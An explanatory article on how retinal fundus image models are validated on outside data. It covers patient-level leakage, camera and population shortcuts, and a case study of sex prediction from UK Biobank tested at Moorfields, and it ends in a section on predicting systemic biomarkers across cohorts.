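# Testing retinal image models on a different camera and different patients: what external validation shows and what it cannot rule out

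## Retinal image models, false cues and the logic of an outside test

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil with a specialised camera that is in effect a low-power microscope with a flash. It shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer lining the eye, and the blood vessels that cross it. It also shows the optic disc, the pale round spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. Eye doctors diagnose several diseases from these features. Diabetic retinopathy, diabetic damage to the retina's small vessels, appears as tiny bulges in the vessel walls, bleeding and fatty deposits. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, widens the hollow in the middle of the disc.

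A retinal image model is a neural network that predicts a disease, a measurement or a trait from a retinal image. Developers train it on photographs that already have labels, such as "glaucoma" or "healthy". The network computes a score from each photograph's pixel values. The training program compares the score with the label, adjusts the network's weights (the millions of numbers inside it) to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The labels don't show where in the picture the evidence lies, so the network can use any pattern that lowers the error, whether it is a haemorrhage or the colour cast of a particular lens. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) notes that networks can even predict a person's age and sex from a fundus photograph.

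Performance is usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.90 for glaucoma, the model gives the diseased eye the higher score in nine out of ten random pairs of diseased and healthy eyes. A clinic needs a yes or a no, so someone must choose the score above which the output counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model calls positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it calls negative. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026), the model was tested on 800 photographs from an unfamiliar camera, 80 of them showing glaucoma. It had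 a sensitivity of 0.950 and a specificity of 0.411, which means it caught 76 of the 80 diseased eyes and wrongly flagged about 424 of the other 720. Its specificity had been 0.93 on photographs from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

### Internal tests, and the same patient twice

That figure of 0.93 came from an internal test, a test on images kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training images. Developers commonly split one collection into three parts, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set that nobody touches until training is over. (The "validation" set in this sense has nothing to do with external validation, which comes later.)

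The simplest way to split the data is at random, photograph by photograph. But people have two eyes and come back for check-ups, so one person's photographs can end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient prevents this by keeping each person's photographs together. Splitting by date, with earlier photographs used for training and later ones for testing, can reveal that a model depended on something temporary, such as a camera the clinic has since replaced. Most other circumstances stay the same, however, and *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, ranks a split by date as a weak form of validation.

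Splitting by photograph does so much harm because a network can recognise a person from their retina. Azizi, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*, trained a network to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, using 30,836 images of 4,500 people. It reached an AUROC of 0.992 on people who were not in its training data, and still reached 0.969 when the images were cropped tightly around the optic disc. A diagnostic network trained on a March photograph of a patient's left eye, labelled "glaucoma", can therefore correctly label a September photograph of the same eye by recognising the vessels, without having learned anything about glaucoma. Researchers call this patient-level leakage.

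Data leakage, in which the training and test sets share images or patients, is easy to cause by accident. Sourav and colleagues examined a public collection of 5,318 photographs from Faridpur in Bangladesh, which cannot be split by patient because it has no patient identifiers. They found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. They also report that Cheng and colleagues, who reported an accuracy of 0.961 on the same collection, had turned the originals into 21,272 altered copies before splitting them, so versions of one photograph could fall in both the training and test sets. Leakage also affects OCT scans, which are cross-sections through the retina. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* found a 92% overlap between the training and test sets in one release of a popular OCT dataset.

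Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, measured the effect of such leakage on a fundus model. They trained a network to recognise fifteen conditions in 20,351 photographs from public collections and Russian clinics. When they split the data by photograph, the mean AUROC was 0.976 and the macro-F1 was 0.931. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive calls that are correct. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the conditions, so a disease with 20 test images counts as much as one with 800.

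Vasilev and colleagues then rebuilt the split by patient. They had no reliable record of which photographs came from the same patient, so they inferred this with a program that traced the vessels in each photograph and assigned two photographs to one person if at least 25 points on the vessel maps lined up. Networks trained and tested on the new split had a mean AUROC of 0.934 and a macro-F1 of 0.623.

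The first fall looks mild and the second severe, but much of that difference comes from how rare some of the diseases are. Suppose 20 of 4,000 test photographs show a rare disease, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for it. Those figures are compatible with a high AUROC. The model finds 18 of the 20 cases but also flags 199 eyes without the disease, so about one positive call in twelve is right and F1 is 0.15. For the rarest conditions, which were hypertensive retinopathy, atherosclerotic changes and signs of lupus, each with fewer than 70 training photographs, F1 fell to between 0.32 and 0.42.

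The networks and the test photographs changed along with the split, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split. For glaucoma, the AUROC even rose from 0.979 to 0.995. Matching by vessels also misses patients whose vessels are hard to see, so some leakage probably remains in the stricter figures. Still, the 0.31 loss in macro-F1 is far too large for these details to explain, and Vasilev and colleagues themselves treat the original scores as an upper bound.

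They also tested the model on 68 cases from clinical practice, where its accuracy was 64.7% (95% confidence interval 52.9% to 76.5%). Thirty-five of the 68 eyes were normal, so calling every eye normal would have scored 51%. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, and 68 cases is a small sample. Part of the gap also comes from the mix of patients, because normal eyes made up about 21% of the internal test set and 51% of the clinical cases. The result is still troubling because the 68 cases came from the same institution and the same devices as training images, so they did not test the model on a new camera.

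### How a picture's origin comes to predict its label

Splitting by patient stops a network from recognising people. It does nothing to stop it from recognising clinics.

A false cue, also called a shortcut or spurious feature, predicts the label in the collected data but has nothing to do with the condition or trait. For example, if one camera tints every picture and the glaucoma clinic uses that camera, the tint becomes a false cue for glaucoma. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists medical examples: the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and a surgeon's pen marks on the skin beside a mole. The camera is the obvious candidate in retinal images. In *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) warn that camera type often confounds large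 fundus collections.

A false cue can arise simply from where the photographs were taken. Suppose 90% of the glaucoma photographs in a collection come from a hospital with camera A, and 90% of the healthy ones come from a screening van with camera B. A network that detects only the camera has a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.90. It will get the same result on any internal test, however carefully the developers separate training patients from test patients, because the test images have the same link between camera and diagnosis. At a clinic that photographs everybody with one camera, its AUROC is 0.5.

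Referral patterns can also create false cues, even when each site photographs cases and controls with the same equipment. If one clinic sends in sicker patients, any feature peculiar to its images will correlate with disease. In the fifteen-disease collection, according to Vasilev and colleagues' counts, a single network of clinics in Yoshkar-Ola and Cheboksary supplied all the training photographs of the three rare conditions whose F1 collapsed. A model could have narrowed down the diagnosis by recognising that network's cameras. This seems not to have helped much, since the cameras' traces were still available after the split by patient and the scores fell anyway.

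A disease can also produce a cue that has little to do with the retina. Cataract, a clouding of the lens, blurs the whole photograph, and Vasilev and colleagues suspect that this blur partly explains their model's AUROC of 0.997 for cataract. A model that relies on blur might well flag a healthy eye if the operator photographed it out of focus.

Patients also differ between datasets, and these differences show in the images. In PAPILA, a public glaucoma dataset, the healthy controls are younger than the patients. Sharma took three networks that turn retinal images into general-purpose features, removed the information about age and sex from those features, and retrained a simple glaucoma classifier on what was left. The AUROC fell by between 0.03 and 0.09. This drop alone proves little, because ageing and glaucoma both alter the optic disc, so removing age might also remove real signs of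 disease. Sharma therefore repeated the test on 79 pairs of eyes, one diseased and one healthy, from people within two years of each other in age. Age could no longer predict the diagnosis in these pairs, and removing it no longer detectably lowered the AUROC. The classifiers had been using age because PAPILA's makers had recruited younger controls. They had also learned some signs of glaucoma, since they still reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched pairs.

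Castro and colleagues list five ways in which the data at a new site can differ from the training data, including how common the disease is and how the annotators label it. Two of the five, acquisition shift and population shift, concern cameras and patients most directly. Acquisition shift is a change in how images are made, such as a different camera, operator, lighting or file processing. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) found that, in a Brazilian cohort, photographs from a Nikon camera were more than twice as likely to be of inadequate quality as those from a Canon. Population shift is a change in who is photographed, such as their age, ancestry, general health or eye disease. It occurs, for example, when a hospital takes a model trained on middle-aged volunteers and uses it on elderly patients with eye disease. The two shifts often occur together, and Castro and colleagues use an imagined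 prostate-scan project to show how the combination can create a false cue. If the research scans are sharper and the research patients younger than those in ordinary clinics, a network may learn to predict cancer from image quality.

### The outside test and its premise

External validation tests the finished, unchanged model on images from a source that supplied none of the data used to build it. *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists* (2018) used both internal and external test sets. The internal set was a random subset of photographs from sources that had also supplied training images, including American screening programmes and UK Biobank, a large British health study. The two external sets came from a veterans' eye clinic in Atlanta and a charity hospital in New Delhi.

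The argument for testing on outside sets is that a false cue depends on local circumstances, such as which machine stood in which room, so a new camera and new patients should break its link with the label. Any performance that remains must then rest on something else, most likely the disease or trait itself.

A drop in performance may mean that a false cue has stopped working, but it can also have other causes. A blurrier camera can hide small haemorrhages from a model that relied on them all along, and a cut-off chosen for one clinic's mix of patients can work poorly at another. Sourav and colleagues saw specificity fall from 0.93 to 0.41, but that fall alone does not show which explanation is correct.

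Passing an external test is evidence against reliance on a false cue only if the link between the cue and the label is broken in the new data, and testing at a different site does not guarantee that. *A Stage-Wise Explainable Pipeline for Arteriolar-to-Venular Ratio Estimation and Retinopathy Screening* (2026) asserts that because shortcuts are specific to a dataset, performance collapses when the device or population changes. This is true only of shortcuts whose link with the label also changes.

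In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a false cue of known strength. They added an artificial marker to training photographs, in a corner outside the retina, and tied its presence to the severity of diabetic retinopathy. They trained an ordinary network on these photographs, then tested it on two public collections not used in training. They measured agreement with the true severity grades using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. On one of the collections, DDR, the network scored 0.680 without the marker, 0.802 when the marker was linked to severity as in training, and 0.644 when the link was reversed.

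All three figures come from outside data. A researcher who had only the middle version would have reported a successful external validation at 0.802, although much of that score depended on the marker. On the other collection, APTOS, the network scored 0.815 without the marker and 0.796 with the link intact, so even comparing those two versions would have suggested that the marker hardly mattered. Reversing the link, however, lowered the score to 0.604.

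Zhang and colleagues' own model ignores everything outside the retina, so the corner marker had no real effect on it. When they moved the marker inside the retina, their model failed too: its score on DDR fell from 0.819 with the link intact to 0.619 with the link reversed. Most of a camera's effects on an image, such as its tint or sharpness, cover the retina itself, so a mask cannot remove them.

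In real data, false cues are not labelled, and researchers cannot reverse them at will. Support for the premise that a cue does not hold at the second site has to come from knowing which cameras and software each site used, who referred the patients, and where the healthy controls came from. The first recommendation from Castro and colleagues is to reconstruct this history. A second hospital may use a different make of camera but, like the first, photograph its suspected cases on the better of two machines. The model can then rely on the same false cue at both hospitals, a known problem with chest X-ray models for COVID-19.

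## Predicting sex from the retina: a UK Biobank model tested at Moorfields

Ophthalmologists who doubt a network's diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy can look for haemorrhages in the photograph, but they cannot check a prediction of sex this way, because doctors cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of fundus photographs, each pair with one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick out the man's. They chose correctly 51.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs scored 52.0%.

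Trust in a model that predicts sex has to rest almost entirely on how it performs on unfamiliar photographs. The prediction has no clinical use because the patient's sex is already on record, but that record gives researchers a reliable label, and the two classes are similar in size. Disease models can also use sex when making a diagnosis. On ODIR-5K, a public collection covering several thousand patients, Sharma found that one glaucoma classifier relied on both sex and age. Removing both from its features still lowered its AUROC when the diseased and healthy patients were matched by age, but not when they were matched by age and sex.

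### From 1.8 million photographs to a model built without code

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained networks on about 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 people. Around 5% of the photographs came from UK Biobank and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The averaged output of ten networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 on both 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients, which surprised ophthalmologists.

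The UK Biobank participants were about 90% white and mostly free of diabetes, while the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. Both sources had supplied training images, so both tests were internal, although later authors have described the EyePACS result as an external validation. The tests show that one model can work for two very different populations after training on both, but not how it would perform on a third.

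In March 2020, a group at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital came close to replicating the 0.97. Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, trained a network on 216,866 photographs from the hospital's health-check centre, which used five models of camera, and reported AUROCs above 0.96. They rescaled the colours of each photograph so that its overall tint and contrast could not influence the prediction. Three months later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97.

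Kim and colleagues' main test set probably suffers from patient-level leakage. They assigned photographs at random, and the training set ended up with 2.6 photographs per person and the test set with 1.2. These figures would have been about the same if each person's photographs had been kept together, so many people must appear in both sets. Kim and colleagues kept people with high blood pressure, people with diabetes and smokers out of training, and the AUROC also exceeded 0.96 in these three groups. These results are better evidence, but they still come from one hospital.

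Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, wanted to know whether doctors who cannot program could build a comparable model. They used Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that takes labelled images and automatically searches for a suitable network design and training settings. They acknowledge that they could not see which design the service had chosen.

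Korot and colleagues trained their model only on UK Biobank data. The abstract gives 84,743 training photographs, but the dataset table lists 84,743 people and 173,819 photographs. The table is almost certainly right, since UK Biobank had photographed the eyes of about 85,000 people and the whole collection had 175,825 images. They split the collection by date and kept all of each participant's photographs in the same set.

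Excluding ungradable images, which specialists judged too poor to assess, the internal test set contained 1,287 photographs of 728 people. The model reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. With "female" as the positive class, sensitivity was 88.8% and specificity was 83.6%. A second training run with the same settings also gave an AUROC of 0.93, although runs with the same score on an internal test can still differ on images from an unfamiliar camera. The gap to Poplin and colleagues' 0.97 is modest for a single model trained on a tenth as many photographs.

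One test photograph came from a participant whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the model predicted the genetic sex. This is weak evidence, because a model that is right about 86% of the time would usually have made that prediction.

### What 252 photographs can establish

Korot and colleagues externally validated the model at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which treats patients referred for specialist care. They took a convenience sample of 400 adults photographed in December 2019. After excluding patients who had opted out of research and ungradable photographs, they had 252 photographs, one per patient. The model's accuracy was 78.6%, its sensitivity 83.9% and its specificity 72.2%. The underlying counts can be calculated from these percentages and the share of women in the sample.

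| | Model's answer: female | Model's answer: male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 115 | 22 | 137 |
| Men | 32 | 83 | 115 |
| Total | 147 | 105 | 252 |

The model's accuracy fell more for men than for women at Moorfields. It misclassified 28% of the men and 16% of the women, compared with 16% and 11% in the internal test. A badly placed operating threshold, which uneven errors like these often suggest, cannot fully explain the result. If the new photographs had only pushed every score towards "female", specificity would have fallen and sensitivity would have risen. Both fell, so the model was worse at telling the sexes apart, and no new threshold would have restored the internal result.

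Korot and colleagues give no AUROC for Moorfields, but one can be estimated from the sensitivity of 83.9% and specificity of 72.2% in the table. If women's and men's scores follow bell curves of the same width, the AUROC is about 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the internal test, close to the reported 0.93, so the assumption seems reasonable.

Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Labelling every Moorfields photograph "female" would be right for 137 of the 252, or 54.4%. The model's accuracy was 24 percentage points higher. In the internal test, where 56% of the participants were women, its accuracy was 30 points higher than the same strategy would have achieved, so by this measure it kept about four-fifths of its advantage at Moorfields.

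The accuracy of 78.6% would probably have been somewhat different with another 252 patients, and a confidence interval estimates this uncertainty. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.786 × 0.214/252), or 0.026. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 73% to 84%. The whole interval is far above 54%, so some of what the model learned was useful at Moorfields. It is also below 86.5%, so the drop in accuracy was probably not due to chance.

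The size of the drop is much less certain. Allowing for chance in both the internal and external tests, the true loss could be from about 2.5 to 13 percentage points. The interval for specificity, which is based on 115 men, runs from 64% to 80%. Halving the width of these intervals would take four times as many patients, around 1,000 in all. Even then, they would reflect only chance variation in which patients came to Moorfields that month. They would not show how the model might perform at another hospital, because the formula treats the choice of hospital as fixed.

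### Eyes with and without foveal disease

To look for the cause of the fall in accuracy from 86.5% to 78.6%, Korot and colleagues marked which Moorfields photographs showed disease at the fovea. They counted any lesion reaching into a central area one optic disc wide, from a macular hole (a break in the centre of the retina) to a single microaneurysm (one of the tiny vessel bulges of diabetic retinopathy). The model predicted sex correctly for 123 of the 144 patients without such a lesion (85.4%) and 75 of the 108 patients with one (69.4%).

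If the model had been as accurate at Moorfields as in UK Biobank, it would have classified about 218 of the 252 photographs correctly, 20 more than it did. About 18 of the 20 extra errors were among the 108 patients with foveal disease. In the other patients, the model was almost as accurate as in UK Biobank, despite the different hospital and camera.

Korot and colleagues also express the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct prediction were 75 to 33 with foveal disease and 123 to 21 without it, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.39. They report 0.36, apparently because their calculation also adjusts for age. The 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.70, which excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Foveal disease was also no more common in one sex than in the other; an imbalance might have distorted the comparison.

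They infer that the fovea is important to the model's prediction. If the model uses the fovea to predict sex, covering it in photographs of healthy eyes should lower accuracy more than covering an equal area elsewhere. They did not test this, but Kim and colleagues did something similar. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kim and colleagues digitally erased either the fovea or the blood vessels from their photographs, and that the AUROC fell. But Kim and colleagues describe training new networks on the vessel-free photographs, which shows where the retina contains information about sex. That may differ from where an earlier network found it.

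Evidence from OCT scans also suggests that the fovea is especially informative about sex. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on retinal images from patients at Bern University Hospital. Each OCT volume consisted of 49 parallel slices through the central retina. In healthy eyes, the slices near the fovea gave the best predictions of sex.

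Still, patients with and without foveal disease differ in other ways too, and the 16-point gap has at least four other possible explanations.

Much foveal disease is age-related. The Moorfields patients had a mean age of 64.0 years (SD 17.7), compared with 55.7 (SD 8.1) in the UK Biobank test set, so many of them were older or younger than almost anyone in the training data. Betzler and colleagues trained a model on 137,511 photographs from a population study in Singapore, and its AUROC was 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people. Munk and colleagues also saw performance decline after age 60.

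Korot and colleagues' regression does not rule out an effect of age on accuracy. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.00, but the regression assumes that every year has the same effect. A model that did well at 55 and badly at both 25 and 85 could produce the same result. Comparing accuracy within age bands would have been more convincing. Still, age probably cannot account for the whole gap. On the bell-curve assumption, accuracies of 85.4% and 69.4% correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.93 and 0.76, a difference more than twice as large as the one between younger and older people in Singapore.

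**Image quality.** A patient with a damaged fovea may struggle to look steadily at the camera's target light, and many older patients have cataracts that blur the photograph. All 252 photographs had passed the graders, but their quality will still have varied, and the regression did not include it. Quality does affect the model's accuracy, which was 77.0% on the UK Biobank photographs that the graders had rejected. But blur could explain the whole gap only if it reduced accuracy at least as much in photographs that passed the graders as in those that failed.

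A microaneurysm beside the fovea usually means diabetes, which damages vessels all over the retina, so the comparison may be between eyes with more and less disease overall. Korot and colleagues call the eyes without foveal disease "healthy" in their abstract, but the graders had looked only for lesions near the fovea, so an eye with glaucoma but an intact fovea would count as healthy.

In Bern, the performance of Munk and colleagues' OCT network depended on the kind of disease. Its AUROC was 0.88 on healthy slices and 0.87 on slices with fluid in or under the retina, even though fluid can badly distort the fovea. On slices with drusen (fatty deposits under the retina) or a related kind of swelling, it fell to 0.73. Munk and colleagues suspect that the network used the choroid, the layer of vessels behind the retina, which these conditions damage or hide. That explanation may not apply to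 Korot and colleagues' model, because a fundus photograph shows much less of the choroid than an OCT scan does. But the Bern results show that a network can lose accuracy on eyes with foveal disease without using the fovea's shape.

UK Biobank's volunteers are mostly healthy, so the network's training images included few haemorrhages or scars, and its output on eyes that had them may have been unpredictable. Those eyes could still contain information about sex that the network did not use. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues further trained two existing networks on 2,071 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, after matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. The first network had previously been trained only on general, non-medical pictures,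 and it reached an AUROC of 0.72 on other eyes with retinopathy. The second had already been trained to predict sex from healthy eyes, and it reached 0.75. The group's earlier network, trained on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, had reached 0.73 on healthy eyes from Vancouver.

Retinopathy evidently does not erase the retinal difference between the sexes, at least in the mild and moderate cases that made up over 90% of that dataset. Adding diseased eyes to the network's training data could therefore help explain the drop in accuracy at Moorfields. Much of the lost accuracy should return if the network simply had not learned to handle lesions, but little of it will if the lesions destroy the tissue that carries the information.

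### The optic disc as a rival to the fovea

Several studies point to a different part of the retina. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which colour each region of a photograph by its apparent influence on the prediction, and asked ophthalmologists to review 100 of them. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. Korot and colleagues' own maps highlighted the disc and the large vessels that arch above and below the fovea.

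Betzler and colleagues compared photographs aimed at different parts of the retina. Among people under 65, the AUROC was 0.91 for photographs centred on the disc, 0.89 for those centred on the macula (the region around the fovea), and 0.85 for those of the periphery. Among older people, the corresponding figures were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.76. The AUROC fell to 0.69 on a subset of 649 peripheral photographs that showed none of the disc.

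Betzler and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the disc matters. It is suggestive, but a photograph taken far enough to one side to miss the disc may also miss much of the macula and the thickest vessels, so the test may have removed more than one candidate at once. They conclude that the fovea and the disc probably both matter, but that they cannot tell which matters more. Their networks also worked less well for Indian participants than for Malay and Chinese participants (AUROC 0.88 against 0.91 on disc-centred photographs), which shows that a single AUROC can hide differences between groups even within one study.

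In 2023, Delavari and colleagues used their network's behaviour to form 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ, then tested each one by taking measurements from 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again in another 400 photographs. In men, the vessels were longer overall, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer retina, and the area around the disc was darker. The vessel-free zone at the centre of the fovea had looked larger in women in the 100 photographs (0.131 against 0.118 in men, as a fraction of the distance between disc and fovea), but the difference disappeared in the 400 (0.129 against 0.130).

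The remaining differences are small, and men and women overlap heavily on all of them. About 15 minutes of instruction and practice still raised the ophthalmologists' score from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the novices did equally well. Because they judged images in pairs, 65.9% is comparable to an AUROC of 0.66. So part of what networks detect is real anatomy that people can learn to see, but most of the gap between 0.66 and 0.97 remains unexplained.

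The subgroup analysis at Moorfields showed where the model failed, but it did not establish that the model uses the fovea. The evidence so far is at least as strong for the optic disc and the vessels.

### How different was Moorfields?

The patients at Moorfields were very different from those in UK Biobank, but the cameras were similar. UK Biobank used the Topcon OCT-1000 MKII and Moorfields used the Topcon OCT-2000. Both machines combine an OCT scanner with a fundus camera, and both took photographs with a 45-degree field of view. Any peculiarity of Topcon's optics, lighting or image processing could have been present at both sites.

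This makes the change in patient population the more likely explanation for the drop, which fits with the model performing almost as well as before on eyes without foveal disease. It also means that the 85.4% result on those eyes is little evidence of how well the model would work on images from a Canon or Zeiss camera.

This matters less for sex than for glaucoma, because a camera cue is much less plausible. UK Biobank photographed men and women on the same model of camera at the same six centres. Even if women had made up 45% of participants at one centre and 65% at another of equal size, a network that recognised only the centre would have been right 60% of the time, well below the model's 86.5%. The way UK Biobank collected its data had therefore already ruled out much of what a test on a different make of camera would check.

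Both datasets were anonymous and came from British populations, so Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some people appeared in both. Any overlap would inflate the result, though the effect must be small. UK Biobank had photographed the eyes of about 85,000 people in a country of more than 65 million, so the 252 Moorfields patients would include at most a handful of them, barring a strange coincidence. Even five shared patients would raise the accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

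Removing ungradable images probably matters more. The graders rejected 32.2% of the Moorfields photographs, which a hospital using the model on every patient would have to include. If the model had lost as much accuracy on those photographs as it did on the rejected ones from UK Biobank, its accuracy on all the Moorfields patients would have been between 75% and 76%. Munk and colleagues trained and tested their fundus network on Bern hospital patients regardless of disease or image quality, and it had an AUROC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 73%.

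Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from few examples*, tested a harder transfer with much smaller training sets. They trained five networks on 1,280 photographs of Vancouver General Hospital patients, sampled without regard to their health. The networks had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69 on other Vancouver patients, but only 0.56 to 0.57 on healthy eyes from the ODIR collection, which pools photographs from several hospitals and many cameras.

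Berk and colleagues suggest that such models may generalise well, since every result was significantly better than chance. But with about 3,000 test photographs, even a very weak signal is statistically significant. The typical network trained on Vancouver photographs scored 0.18 above chance on that dataset and 0.06 above chance on ODIR, losing about two-thirds of its advantage. Foveal disease cannot explain the drop, because the ODIR eyes were the healthy ones. Networks trained on ODIR and tested on Vancouver photographs lost far less, with a typical score falling from 0.62 to 0.59.

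Models trained on small datasets are fragile, so these figures do not predict how Korot and colleagues' network would perform on the same photographs. Betzler and colleagues mention that Rim's group, which predicted sex among many other traits, found that its networks generalised well. But the Vancouver result shows that a sex model can lose most of its ability at another hospital even when the new patients have healthy eyes. The Moorfields test barely examined this possibility because its camera was closely related to the one used in UK Biobank.

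### The photographs the graders rejected

Korot and colleagues also ran their model on the 714 UK Biobank photographs they had removed from the internal test set. Its accuracy was 77.0%, with a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 71.2%. These figures imply that about 51% of the photographs came from women, so the model was 26 percentage points more accurate than always guessing female. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 80%.

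Korot and colleagues call the drop in accuracy slight, but the error rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0%, which is more than a slight change. Even so, 23.0% is strikingly low for photographs that two retina specialists had considered too poor to use. Korot and colleagues attribute this to the network picking up "subtle pixel-level luminance variations" that people cannot see. In support, they report that its heat maps highlighted similar regions in ungradable and gradable photographs.

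If a model can tell a man from a woman when the retina is barely visible, it may be using something other than the retina. A fundus photograph can contain shadows from the eyelashes or dark edges caused by a small pupil, and these could differ between men and women. If so, they would also differ at Moorfields. They would then be a shared cue, a false cue whose link with the label also holds at the new site, and external validation would not expose it.

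The 9.5-point fall in accuracy is evidence against the strong form of this suspicion, that the network relied only on the surroundings of the retina. Such a network should have lost little accuracy when the retina became harder to see, unless the same blur also hid the surroundings. The remaining accuracy is still unexplained.

Much of it may be explained by the demanding standard for a gradable photograph. To pass, a photograph had to show the disc, the macula and the main vessels adequately, and be sharp enough to rule out microaneurysms, which are among the smallest features that graders look for. A photograph could therefore fail even when its disc and large vessels were plainly visible. The specialists could not always agree, so a grading algorithm was used for 122 photographs from the two collections, and it rejected 70 of them.

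Coarse anatomy of this kind can be enough to predict sex fairly accurately. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple statistical model that uses 42 measurements from each photograph, including the angles of the main vessels, how oval the disc is, and the average colour at the fovea and in eight patches around the disc. None of these measurements requires a view of a microaneurysm. The model predicted sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. An earlier version was 77.9% accurate in people in their twenties and only 63.2% accurate in children with a mean age of 8.5. The study excluded eyes that could not be measured clearly, so its figures don't apply directly to ungradable photographs, but they show that a model can reach an accuracy near 77% using features that would survive a moderate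 blur.

Munk and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They randomly sampled 260 of their network's predictions and sorted the photographs by whether the disc and macula were visible. The network was right on 145 of the 206 photographs that showed both, but on only 25 of the 54 that showed neither, which is no better than chance. They conclude that sex prediction works only if a photograph shows the disc and the macula. Fifty-four photographs are too few to support so firm a conclusion, since the 95% interval for 25 out of 54 reaches up to about 60%. Theirs was also a different network trained on different data, so it may behave differently from the UK Biobank model.

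Sorting the photographs the same way would largely settle whether Korot and colleagues' model relies on the anatomy, since they report only one accuracy across all 714 photographs. If accuracy falls to about 50% in photographs where the anatomy is no longer visible, the remaining 77.0% accuracy came from discs and vessels still visible in the others. If it stays well above 50%, the next step is to black out the whole retina and test whether the model can still predict sex from the edges.

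## Predicting blood tests and body measurements across seven cohorts

In *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs*, Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to predict 47 facts about a person from the retina: age and sex, body measurements, blood pressure, blood counts, blood fats, diabetes, and markers of inflammation and of liver, thyroid and kidney function. They call these systemic biomarkers because they describe the whole body. They trained a separate network for each target, with the same standard design. Their 236,257 photographs came from UK Biobank and six Asian cohorts: three from Singapore, two from South Korean health screening centres, and one from Beijing.

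UK Biobank, the only European cohort, was an external test set, so the networks were trained only on retinal images from Asian participants. The other external tests also used Asian cohorts.

### What remained of each prediction abroad

Most of the targets are quantities, so AUROC does not apply to them directly. Rim and colleagues used R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone. If heights in a mixed group have a standard deviation of 9.5 cm, predicting the average for everyone gives a typical error of 9.5 cm. The model's typical error is that figure multiplied by √(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.42 brings it down to 7.2 cm, and an R² of 0.08 only to 9.1 cm.

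| Target | R², internal test | R², external tests | Share of internal R² kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle mass | 0.52 | 0.33 (one cohort) | 63% |
| Height | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 19% to 67% |
| Creatinine | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 3% to 68% |
| Body weight | 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.19 | 11% to 53% |

Creatinine is a muscle waste product that doctors measure in the blood to check kidney function. For height, weight and creatinine, the lowest external R² came from UK Biobank. Even in the best Asian cohort, the networks lost about a third of their R² for height and creatinine and nearly half for weight. Rim and colleagues therefore limit their claim to populations of similar ethnic background.

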